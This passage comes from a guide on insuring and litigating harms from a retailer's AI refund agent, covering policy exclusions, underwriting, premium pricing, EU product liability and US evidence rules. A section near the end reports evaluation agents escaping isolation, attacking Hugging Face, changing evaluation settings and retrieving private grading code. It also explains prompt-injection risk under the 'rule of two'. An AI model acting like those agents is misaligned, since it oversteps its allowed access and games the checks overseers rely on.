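Some insurers may decide against a broad exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, points out that such an exclusion makes a policy less attractive, so an insurer might prefer to keep the risk and charge more. The retailer can check for an exclusion by reading its policy, including any forms the insurer attached at the last renewal.

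These exclusions don't affect forbidden refunds, because general liability policies cover claims by other people, not money the retailer pays out by mistake. They matter more when the agent gives bad advice. If the agent tells a customer that a recalled heater is safe and the heater starts a fire, the customer may sue for the damage. A policy with silent cover might pay, but the insurer could refuse under CG 40 47.

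The vendor's insurance matters too, because a vendor's promise to pay for forbidden refunds is worth little if the vendor can't afford them. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, which software vendors normally rely on. The retailer should therefore ask to see the vendor's policy.

### The dispute over "arising out of"

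Suppose an employee wrote the reply about the heater but took the product details from a summary the agent wrote. The insurer could argue that the fire arose out of generative AI because the error began in the summary. The retailer could argue that the fire arose out of the employee's failure to check the summary.

Rosanes reads the wording broadly, so that the exclusion applies if the work had any connection to AI, however small. A contractor who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on the whole project. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage says more cautiously that the exclusion could apply if the AI's work contributed to the claim. On his reading, an AI-written estimate would not trigger the exclusion if the roof leaked because of a bad tile.

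American courts often read "arising out of" as requiring only a loose causal link. But they also tend to read exclusions narrowly and to resolve doubts against the insurer that wrote them. These practices conflict when an exclusion uses the phrase, so results may vary between states until courts have decided some cases.

The definition of generative AI is also broad. It covers any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code, so it clearly includes the refund agent's language model. Trout and colleagues consider the definition workable for an exclusion but note that it does not distinguish systems that only produce content from agents that take actions.

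### What underwriters want to know

An insurer that covers the refund agent has to decide how risky it is. The table takes some of the questions that Trout and colleagues recommend and applies them to the agent.

| Underwriter's question | Answer for the refund agent | Evidence the retailer can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Who deals with the agent? | Customers, directly | The description of the deployment |
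| Does it recommend actions or carry them out? | It pays refunds up to $200 by itself | The payment system's rule and the log of test requests |
| How much do people oversee it? | Staff approve larger refunds | The approval log, and the share of planted bad requests that staff reject |
| How does the firm control changes? | The vendor can replace the model | The notice clause, and model identifiers from the logs |
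| Who manages the risk, and with what powers? | The compliance officer, who can order a shutdown | A written procedure and a record of practice shutdowns |
| What has already gone wrong? | Six forbidden refunds in a sample from the pilot | The incident log, including near misses |

An underwriter may also ask whether the person in charge understands common safeguards, such as the "rule of two", which says that an agent should have at most two of three powers: handling untrusted input, reading private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. If an agent has all three, a hostile message could make it reveal or misuse private data. The refund agent has all three, because it reads customers' messages, opens their orders, and sends replies and issues refunds. An officer who can explain this, and show how the payment limit contains part of the danger, will make a better impression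 than one who only states that the agent is secure.

Questionnaires are weak evidence because applicants often answer them wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to require audits and regular tests as well, and to offer lower premiums to firms that give testers deeper access.

### A price for the refund agent

Insurers usually base prices on past claims. Few claims involve agents so far, and the technology changes so quickly that old claims may be a poor guide. Trout and colleagues propose using test results instead. Tests on realistic work estimate how often an agent fails, while simulated attacks show how costly the worst failures could be. Their pricing formula can be simplified to

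premium = (cost per failure × failure rate × amount of use × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments reflect the design of the system, the industry and the risk that many customers suffer losses together.

The refund agent handles 480,000 conversations a year. Suppose software checks 12,000 pilot conversations and finds six forbidden refunds, averaging $120 each. The failure rate is 0.05%, so the expected loss is

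480,000 × 0.0005 × $120 = $28,800 a year

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, which gives an estimate of $57,600. A cautious insurer might start from this higher figure because it can't rule out a failure rate that high. Checking more conversations can lower the price of insurance even if the agent doesn't improve. If the retailer checked 120,000 conversations and found 60 forbidden refunds, the observed rate would be the same, but the upper bound would fall to about 0.062% and the cautious estimate to about $36,000.

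A faulty update from the vendor could make every conversation for a day end in a forbidden refund. That would be about 1,315 refunds totaling $160,000, more than five years of ordinary losses. If the insurer gives this a 10% chance each year, the expected annual loss rises by $16,000. With a 30% margin for costs and profit, the premium rises from about $41,000 to $64,000.

The average still understates the problem for an insurer with many such customers. If 1,000 similar retailers make independent mistakes, their combined losses will be close to $28.8 million every year. But if all of them use the same vendor, one faulty update costs $160 million in a day. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why selling more policies doesn't solve this. If a shared failure has probability q and adds D to each customer's loss, then as the number of policies grows,

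standard deviation of the average loss per policy → D × √(q(1 − q))

For the refund agent, this is $160,000 × 0.3, or $48,000 per policy, however many policies the insurer sells. The insurer needs capital or insurance of its own to survive a bad year, and it passes the cost on to policyholders.

The retailer can reduce this risk itself. On the day of the faulty update, the agent would issue about 55 forbidden refunds an hour, costing $6,600. The hourly check in the retailer's safety case pauses the agent at $5,000, so the first check would stop it. An underwriter should value that check more than a small improvement in the failure rate, provided the update can't disable it.

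### Pricing from an agent's actions

Xu and colleagues tested a more detailed method in June 2026. They estimated the loss from each task instead of setting one price for everyone who uses a product. The estimate was based on the customer, the type of work and the trace, which is the record of the agent's actions. Fixed rules scored each action for how hard it was to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it was, when it came in the task, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. Actions that changed nothing, such as reading a file, scored zero. The method then combined the scores with the value at risk and the policy's terms to estimate what an insurer would pay.

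The researchers first tried this on 25,000 simulated tasks for four types of customer. A single price per product was off by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for prices based on traces. The "true" losses used to measure these errors came from the researchers' own rules, not from claims, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the gap suggests. Experts reviewed 300 of the resulting labels and accepted 295 unchanged, which supports the logic of the rules but not the size of the losses.

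The study also used 1,000 real traces from coding agents, though the dollar amounts were still estimates. Accurate pricing did not reduce the worst losses, since a premium only determines who pays for them. When the method was also used to decide which tasks to stop or send for review, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. This matched the protection from a panel of AI reviewers, but with 18.8% of tasks sent for review instead of 51.3%.

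The scores were only modestly good at distinguishing failed tasks from successful ones. When the researchers ranked 5,000 coding traces by risk, a failed task ranked above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Failures may be harder to detect in customer service, because an agent can fail by doing too little. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a refund, its trace may contain no risky action.

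The refund agent meets the study's main condition, which is a defined role with limited permissions and comparable past tasks. Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can't price a general-purpose agent this way, because nobody can say which past tasks resemble the next one.

### What affirmative policies pay for

ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voice agents, announced in February that it was the first company to have active insurance based on AIUC-1 certification. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarises an interview with AIUC's Rune Kvist, describes two triggers for payment: financial loss caused by a hallucination, and leaked data. Traditional insurers back the policy. FinTech Global's *ElevenLabs unveils first AI insurance for voice agents* gives the example of an agent that gives a customer incorrect information.

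A policy triggered by hallucination might not cover forbidden refunds. If a customer tricks the refund agent into paying $150, the agent may not have invented anything, and the insurer could say that no hallucination occurred. A buyer also needs to know whether it can claim under the policy or only the vendor can, and what the limit, deductible and exclusions are.

ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate in a typical category would be about 0.7%, and it would apply only to situations like those in the tests. An underwriter would also want to know the number of failures.

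In November, Cowbell launched a separate policy for small firms, aimed at agents' mistakes that ordinary cyber and general liability policies don't cover (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy, but that wouldn't help with refunds (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Harbor, a start-up, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading*). Its blocking software would run inside the deployment, so the retailer would have to test it like any other control.

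*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) explains that cyber insurers have spent years defining a hack. An agent's misuse of its own valid permissions may not fit that definition, because nobody broke in.

According to Trout and colleagues, separate AI policies have limits of up to $50 million, while AI cover added to an existing policy often has its own lower limit. They describe today's products as expensive, hard to obtain and often narrow.

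An exclusion for failures of the underlying model could decide whether the retailer gets any money. Trout and colleagues recommend this exclusion because three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use. If the agent invents a return deadline, the insurer may blame the model, Fable 5.2, and refuse to pay. Without detailed logs, neither side could show whether the model or the vendor's software was at fault.

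The other is the aggregation clause, which determines whether related losses count as one. Suppose the policy has a $5,000 deductible for each loss. The insurer pays about $155,000 if the faulty update counts as one loss, but nothing if it counts as 1,315 separate losses of about $120. The retailer should ask for wording that treats all losses from one update as a single loss. With the same deductible, the insurer would never pay for the retailer's ordinary mistakes, so the policy would mainly protect against events like the faulty update.

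### When a statement on the application is false

An insurer sets its terms based on what the applicant tells it. If an important statement proves false, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim or rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as if it had never existed. Some American states let an insurer rescind over an honest mistake if it was important enough, while others require intent to deceive or a link between the false statement and the loss.

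Under English law, an insurer's remedy for a misleading application for a business policy depends on the applicant's fault. If the applicant misled the insurer deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can cancel the policy and keep the premium. If the applicant made a careless mistake, the insurer may still have to pay part of the claim. For example, if it charged $41,000 but would have charged $64,000 had it known the truth, it could reduce its payment to about 64% of the claim.

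In 2022, Travelers sued to rescind a cyber insurance policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Travelers alleged that the company used it only to protect its firewall. Within about two months, the two sides agreed to void the policy, which left the company without that cover for the attack.

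Claims about agents are more prone to such mistakes, because the person signing often can't check them and a later update can make them outdated. After a loss, the insurer will have a reason to check them closely. Trout and colleagues expect claims staff to use logs to compare what a policyholder did with what it had promised.

| Tempting statement | Why it is dangerous to sign | Safer answer |
|---|---|---|
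| "A person reviews every large refund." | The log shows approvals, not whether anybody read the case | "From 1 to 31 March, a signed-in employee approved every refund above $200 before payment." |
| "Fewer than 1% of replies are misleading." | The March sample doesn't establish this | "Reviewers found two misleading replies in a random sample of 500 from March." |
| "The agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2." | The vendor may replace the model during the policy | "The logs for 1 April show Fable 5.2. The vendor must announce replacements." |
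| "The agent is aligned and has no hidden goals." | Nobody can verify it today | "We can't verify the model's goals. The payment system rejects unapproved refunds above $200." |

The last statement is the most dangerous, because the officer would be certifying something that the laboratory can't prove. Even if the statement is true, the retailer may be unable to defend it after a strange incident. If the form allows only "yes" or "no", the officer can attach an explanation and ask the insurer to confirm in writing that it accepts the explanation. The insurer may then charge more or decline, but the retailer will find out before a loss. The officer should also check whether the policy requires the retailer to report changes, such as a new model or broader permissions.

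### Whether insurers will enforce good evidence

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers can succeed where ordinary assurance firms struggle because an insurer that accepts poor evidence has to pay the claims. AIUC's founders give the same reason. An insurer can also refuse careless applicants and reward careful ones. Insurers of nuclear plants have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for strong security.

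Their best historical example comes from medicine. Insurers and American anaesthetists pooled data on malpractice claims, identified what had gone wrong and promoted safer practices, which earned premium reductions of 15 to 25%. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other medical advances probably helped, but many people credit this work with much of the improvement.

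Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. Insurers did not share their data, used inconsistent wording and, when competition was strong, had little power to demand better security. Trout and colleagues think an earlier push for multi-factor authentication might have reduced the ransomware wave of 2020 and 2021. Even when a business has cyber insurance, the policy covers only 28% of losses in the average breach. Scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers have reduced harm, partly because insured victims may attract criminals.

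Some evidence suggests that insurers do improve security. The best-performing quarter of cyber insurers consistently pay out a smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market average, and their advantage grew during the ransomware wave. In a survey of German businesses, losses among insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But careful firms may be more likely to buy insurance, so these figures don't show how much the insurers improved security.

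AI insurers have also seen few claims, so they can't easily tell which tests predict losses and may reward firms for passing the wrong ones. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, considered their policyholders' management of AI risk adequate. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, but they suggest that underwriters aren't yet asking hard questions.

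Correlated losses are a more basic problem for the argument. An insurer has a reason to demand evidence only about losses it expects to pay. If it excludes failures of the underlying model because one failure could cause losses for many customers at once, it has much less reason to examine the model, which is also the part the retailer is least able to check. Insurers are therefore more likely to require evidence about payment limits, logs and updates, which they can inspect easily and which affect the claims they pay. If an insurer covers the refund agent but excludes model failures, the retailer can take this as a favourable opinion of its payment controls, but not of Fable 5.2.

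## Proving what happened after an agent causes harm

If a loss ends in a lawsuit, the claimant has to prove what the agent did and why a company should pay for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages because its chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. The passenger had a screenshot of the reply, which contradicted the policy on the airline's website, and he didn't have to show how the chatbot worked or why it gave that answer. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

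### What a claimant must prove

The passenger's claim was based on a form of negligence. Product liability is the other main basis for a claim, and it doesn't depend on whether the company was careful. The table compares negligence with product liability under the new EU rules.

| | Negligence | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | A person or company to whom the defendant owed a duty of care | People, but not companies |
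| What the claimant must prove | A duty, a failure to take reasonable care, and a resulting loss | A defect, damage, and a causal link between them |
| Does it help the defendant to have been careful? | Yes | Not by itself |
| Purely financial losses | Often excluded | Excluded |

American states have their own product liability laws, and courts there are still deciding whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the chatbot service Character.AI go ahead.

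The claimant normally bears the burden of proof. An auditor without a record can call a claim undecidable, but a court has to decide for one side, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden loses. Suppose a customer says the refund agent promised a refund on 9 March, and nobody has a copy of the conversation. The customer's testimony may be enough if the judge believes it. Otherwise the customer loses, even though nobody has shown that the agent didn't promise one.

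### How sure a court has to be

In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that each fact is more likely than not to be true, which lawyers often explain as a probability above 50%. Auditors need a higher level of confidence to give reasonable assurance, and scientists often require a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

The retailer's March sample, with two misleading replies in 500, did not establish with 95% confidence that the rate of misleading replies was below 1%. But a judge who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would now put the chance that it is below 1% at about 88%. The officer is therefore right to leave the claim marked "not established", although a court applying a lower standard of proof could still reasonably accept it.

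Courts also apply the standard to each element separately. A claimant who shows a 70% chance that the retailer was careless and a 70% chance that the carelessness caused the loss would normally win. If the two were independent, the chance that both are true would be only 49%.

If only 1% of the agent's replies are wrong and a customer disputes one without other evidence, that reply was probably right, but a screenshot of it can outweigh the error rate.

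### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, explicitly covers software, including software that a company supplies free of charge in the course of business. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the directive it replaces. The new rules apply to products that first reach the EU market, or first go into service there, after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old directive covered only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

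The Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states have to pass by 9 December. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry's draft, with no government bill before parliament. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company, so an injured Austrian might have to rely on the old law or seek compensation from the state for the delay. Januschewsky sensibly advises Austrian software firms to act as if the new law already applied, because the Directive leaves Austria little room to change it.

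### Why lost refunds fall outside and a burnt living room falls inside

The Directive compensates people for three kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless they use it only for work; and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. A claimant who has suffered one of these can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as missed wages. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that firms selling agents under their own brand are therefore liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

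The Directive therefore does not cover the refund agent's usual mistakes. A forbidden refund costs the retailer money, and the retailer is a company. A customer who is wrongly refused an $80 refund is a person, but has lost only money. The retailer and the customer both have to rely on a contract or on other national law.

Now suppose the retailer sells smart heaters in Germany and gives the agent a tool for restarting them remotely. A customer complains that a heater has switched itself off. The agent restarts it, although the manufacturer has recalled that model. The heater overheats, burns the customer's hand and causes fire damage in the living room. The injury and the damage to the home both count.

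If the agent had only told the customer that the heater was safe, the customer's claim would be harder to win. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A vendor would argue that a wrong reply is also just information. The customer could answer that the defective product was the software that produced the reply, but the courts haven't settled how the new rules treat such replies.

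The customer in the restart case could claim against the vendor as the agent's manufacturer, and perhaps against the laboratory as the maker of a defective component. The retailer may count as a manufacturer too if it presents the agent under its own name. When several companies are liable, the customer can recover the full amount from any of them. The vendor's contract may cap its liability to the retailer at one year's fees, but can't limit its liability to the injured customer.

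### Disclosure and presumptions

The injured customer still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but has no access to the agent's logs or instructions. Once the customer has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to present technical evidence in an understandable form, so sending the customer raw logs may not be enough. A vendor that needs evidence from the customer can also request disclosure.

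The Directive then lets the court presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
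| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these. The vendor might produce a log showing that the heater restarted because the customer pressed a button.

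The first presumption concerns evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it may not help if the agent's vendor never kept a log. The customer could then try the argument in the last row, that without a log the defect is excessively difficult to prove. Until courts have decided some cases, nobody can be sure how they will treat a vendor that chose to keep few records.

European courts had already accepted indirect proof in some cases. Mondaq, a publisher of legal articles, describes two rulings by the Court of Justice. In 2015 the Court held that a pacemaker could count as defective because its product group had an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the particular device was faulty. In 2017 it allowed courts to use serious, specific and consistent presumptions in vaccine cases even without a scientific consensus. The first ruling could be relevant to AI models, since thousands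 of deployments may share one version. But patients' lives depended on the devices in that case, so a court might not extend the ruling to a shopping assistant.

The vendor can also normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. That defence fails if the defect comes from software or updates within the vendor's control, or from a missing safety update. A vendor that replaces the agent's model with a worse one therefore can't escape liability by showing that the original was safe.

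It might argue instead that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. But the defect in the heater case is that the agent could restart a recalled heater, and an ordinary test could have revealed that even if the model had a hidden goal, which no test can reliably rule out. Member states can also keep or introduce laws that restrict this defence.

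### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

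Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly taken the same view (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

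Both sides' arguments describe the gap in the law imprecisely. The AI Act sets duties and fines, but it doesn't give an injured person a general right to compensation. The Product Liability Directive covers an explosion in a house, so the charger is a poor example of what is missing. The directive does not cover financial loss, or harm to a company whose systems somebody else's agent has attacked. Product law is also hard to apply to a risk that arises during testing, before a company has put anything on the market.

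The United States has a similar debate. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several senators for civil and criminal liability. This liability would apply to users of advanced models as well as their makers, so a retailer has reason to follow the debate too.

### Reasonable care in American courts

American negligence law asks whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

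B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Courts rarely calculate this, but it describes the comparison well. Suppose that checking every reply about a recalled product would cost the retailer $2,000 a year and prevent a fire that would cost $500,000. If the chance of such a fire is 0.1% a year, the expected loss is $500, and the retailer could reasonably skip the check. If the pilot turns up wrong answers about recalls and the chance looks more like 1%, the expected loss is $5,000, and skipping the check is hard to defend.

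Many states don't let claimants recover purely financial losses through negligence claims, with exceptions such as negligent misrepresentation. Most refund disputes therefore fall under contract and consumer law.

Following a standard or holding a certificate is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In a 1932 case, the owners of two tugboats argued that few tugs carried the radio receivers that would have warned them of a storm. The court held them liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A retailer that followed ISO/IEC 42001 could be held liable for the same reason. In many states, breaking a safety law does much more to prove negligence than obeying one does to disprove it.

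A certificate also helps only if it covers the agent that caused the harm. The report behind it may damage the firm's case. If the auditor noted that nobody had tested the refund tool, the claimant will ask why the retailer launched it. The retailer may also need the auditor to testify, since hearsay rules can keep a written statement out of evidence if its author isn't in court to answer questions.

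### Experts and evidence produced by AI

Many disputes about agents will need an expert witness. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling the expert must show that the testimony will more likely than not help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, and apply reliable methods in a reliable way. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges have considered whether a method can be tested, what its error rate is, whether other experts have reviewed it, and how widely they accept it. Some state courts look mainly at how widely experts accept the method.

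An expert witness should have little trouble defending testimony that compares the refund agent's replies with the return policy. If the expert instead uses a probe of the model's internal activity to testify that the agent was lying, they would face questions about how often the probe gives false alarms and whether anyone had tested it on this model.

Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when a party offers an AI's output without an expert witness. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who presents a facial recognition result after merely pressing the button. To close this gap, the committee drafted Rule 707, which would subject such output to the same reliability tests as expert testimony. Its revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI produced the output, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional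 cases, such as convincing validation tests.

The rule would probably not affect the retailer's payment log, which is an ordinary business record. It also seems not to apply to a customer's screenshot used to show what the agent wrote, rather than that the agent was right. But the rule could cover an AI judge's finding that only 0.4% of replies were misleading, if an employee presented it without an expert.

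Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has not taken effect and may never do so. The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the draft yet and to consult technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

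Legal scholars disagree about the remedy too. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who agrees that there is a gap and proposes a solution based on hearsay. The committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit because it relies on cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

The draft is still a useful guide to what judges may ask. The questions Furman lists are whether anyone validated the system in similar circumstances, which records it keeps and deletes, whether someone else can reproduce the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it.

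### Safety statements that lack evidence

A safety claim can itself create liability. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual advertising claim before they make it. The company must produce that evidence, and a claim without it can be unlawful even if nobody proves the claim false. A vendor that advertises "99% of attacks resisted" and only then orders the test has broken this rule.

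In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time in independent tests on general text. The settlement bars Workado from making such claims without evidence. Like the Texas action against Pieces Technologies over its hallucination rates, the case centered on a precise number that a regulator could check.

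Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. These lawsuits concern a broader claim. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. The states still have to prove their allegations. "Safe" is too vague for an auditor to check, but a court can ask what ordinary customers would have understood by it and whether the company knew facts that contradicted it.

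Securities law protects investors rather than customers. Investors who sue for fraud generally must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made an important false statement, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. They did not admit or deny the findings. Adding "we believe" to a claim doesn't remove the legal risk, because an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

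The retailer takes on some of these risks when it repeats the brochure's claims. If it promises on its website that "a person reviews every large refund", it has made that promise itself and needs the evidence to support it.

### What investigators could establish about the July 2026 break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how much investigators can establish when they have good records. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. In a brief independent investigation published in August 2026, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI reported that on 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

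METR was more tentative about why the agents did it. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than stealing answer keys. That may be right, but an agent with either motive could take many of the same actions, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused its behaviour.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Because the allegation is about what the company should have foreseen and prevented, the state may not have to prove what the agents' goals were. Evidence that the isolation failed would help, but neither that nor a count of the agents would be enough to show that OpenAI was careless. The state would also want evidence of what the company knew beforehand, what earlier tests had found and which precautions it had considered.

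The same division applies to a much smaller dispute, such as one over a retailer's refund. The payment log can show that the agent paid $400, but proving carelessness depends on what the retailer and the vendor knew when they let the agent pay it.

### What the officer's file should hold

The officer should build the file before anything goes wrong, because many of these records are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

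| What to keep | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|
| The vendor's brochure, written answers and contract, with dates | What the vendor promised and what the retailer relied on |
| Each rewritten claim, its decision rule and the verdict | What the officer checked before launch |
| Model identifiers, instructions, tools and settings for each period | Which agent the customer dealt with |
| Copies of payment, approval and message records, with their hashes held by an outsider | What the agent did, and that nobody has changed the copies |
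| Test reports, including failed tests and planted mistakes | Which risks the retailer knew about |
| Complaints, incidents and near misses, with the response to each | Whether the retailer acted on warnings |
| The launch decision, with the names of those who made it and their reasons | Whether the retailer took reasonable care |
| Safety statements to customers, insurers and investors, with the evidence behind each | Whether each statement had a basis when the retailer made it |

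Some of these records have to last for years. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The vendor may delete its conversation logs long before then, and privacy law may require the retailer to delete some personal data. The officer therefore needs a retention schedule that a lawyer has approved.

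After a serious incident, the officer should stop automatic deletion of relevant records and ask the vendor in writing to do the same, including for records the laboratory holds. American federal courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence once it should expect a lawsuit. If the party destroyed evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party.

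### When candid records are used against the firm

A thorough file also contains the claimant's best evidence. Suppose the officer tested staff with 20 planted bad refunds and they rejected only 8. If the retailer changed nothing and a bad approval later harmed a customer, the customer's lawyer would use the test to show that the retailer knew its safeguard was weak. If the retailer had never run the test, it could at least say it didn't know.

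Some firms respond by writing less down. This protects them less than it seems, because a court can ask what a reasonable retailer would have found out, and a firm with no records has little evidence that it took care. A known weakness is most damaging when the file shows no response to it. The officer should therefore record what the retailer did about each finding, or why it decided a repair was not worth the cost. Entries should state only what the officer observed. "Staff rejected 8 of 20 planted requests on 14 March" is useful, but "approvals are a disaster waiting to happen" adds no information and could be quoted against the retailer.

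In the United States, a lawyer's confidential advice is usually privileged, and work that a firm does because it expects a lawsuit is protected to a lesser degree. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into a routine test report won't make it privileged. If the retailer shares legal advice with its vendor or insurer, that advice may lose its privilege. The officer should keep legal advice in a separate file and assume that a judge may read everything else.

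Federal courts don't allow a claimant to use repairs made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, although they may admit evidence of the repairs for other purposes. The retailer can therefore fix the agent after an incident without the repair counting as an admission of fault.
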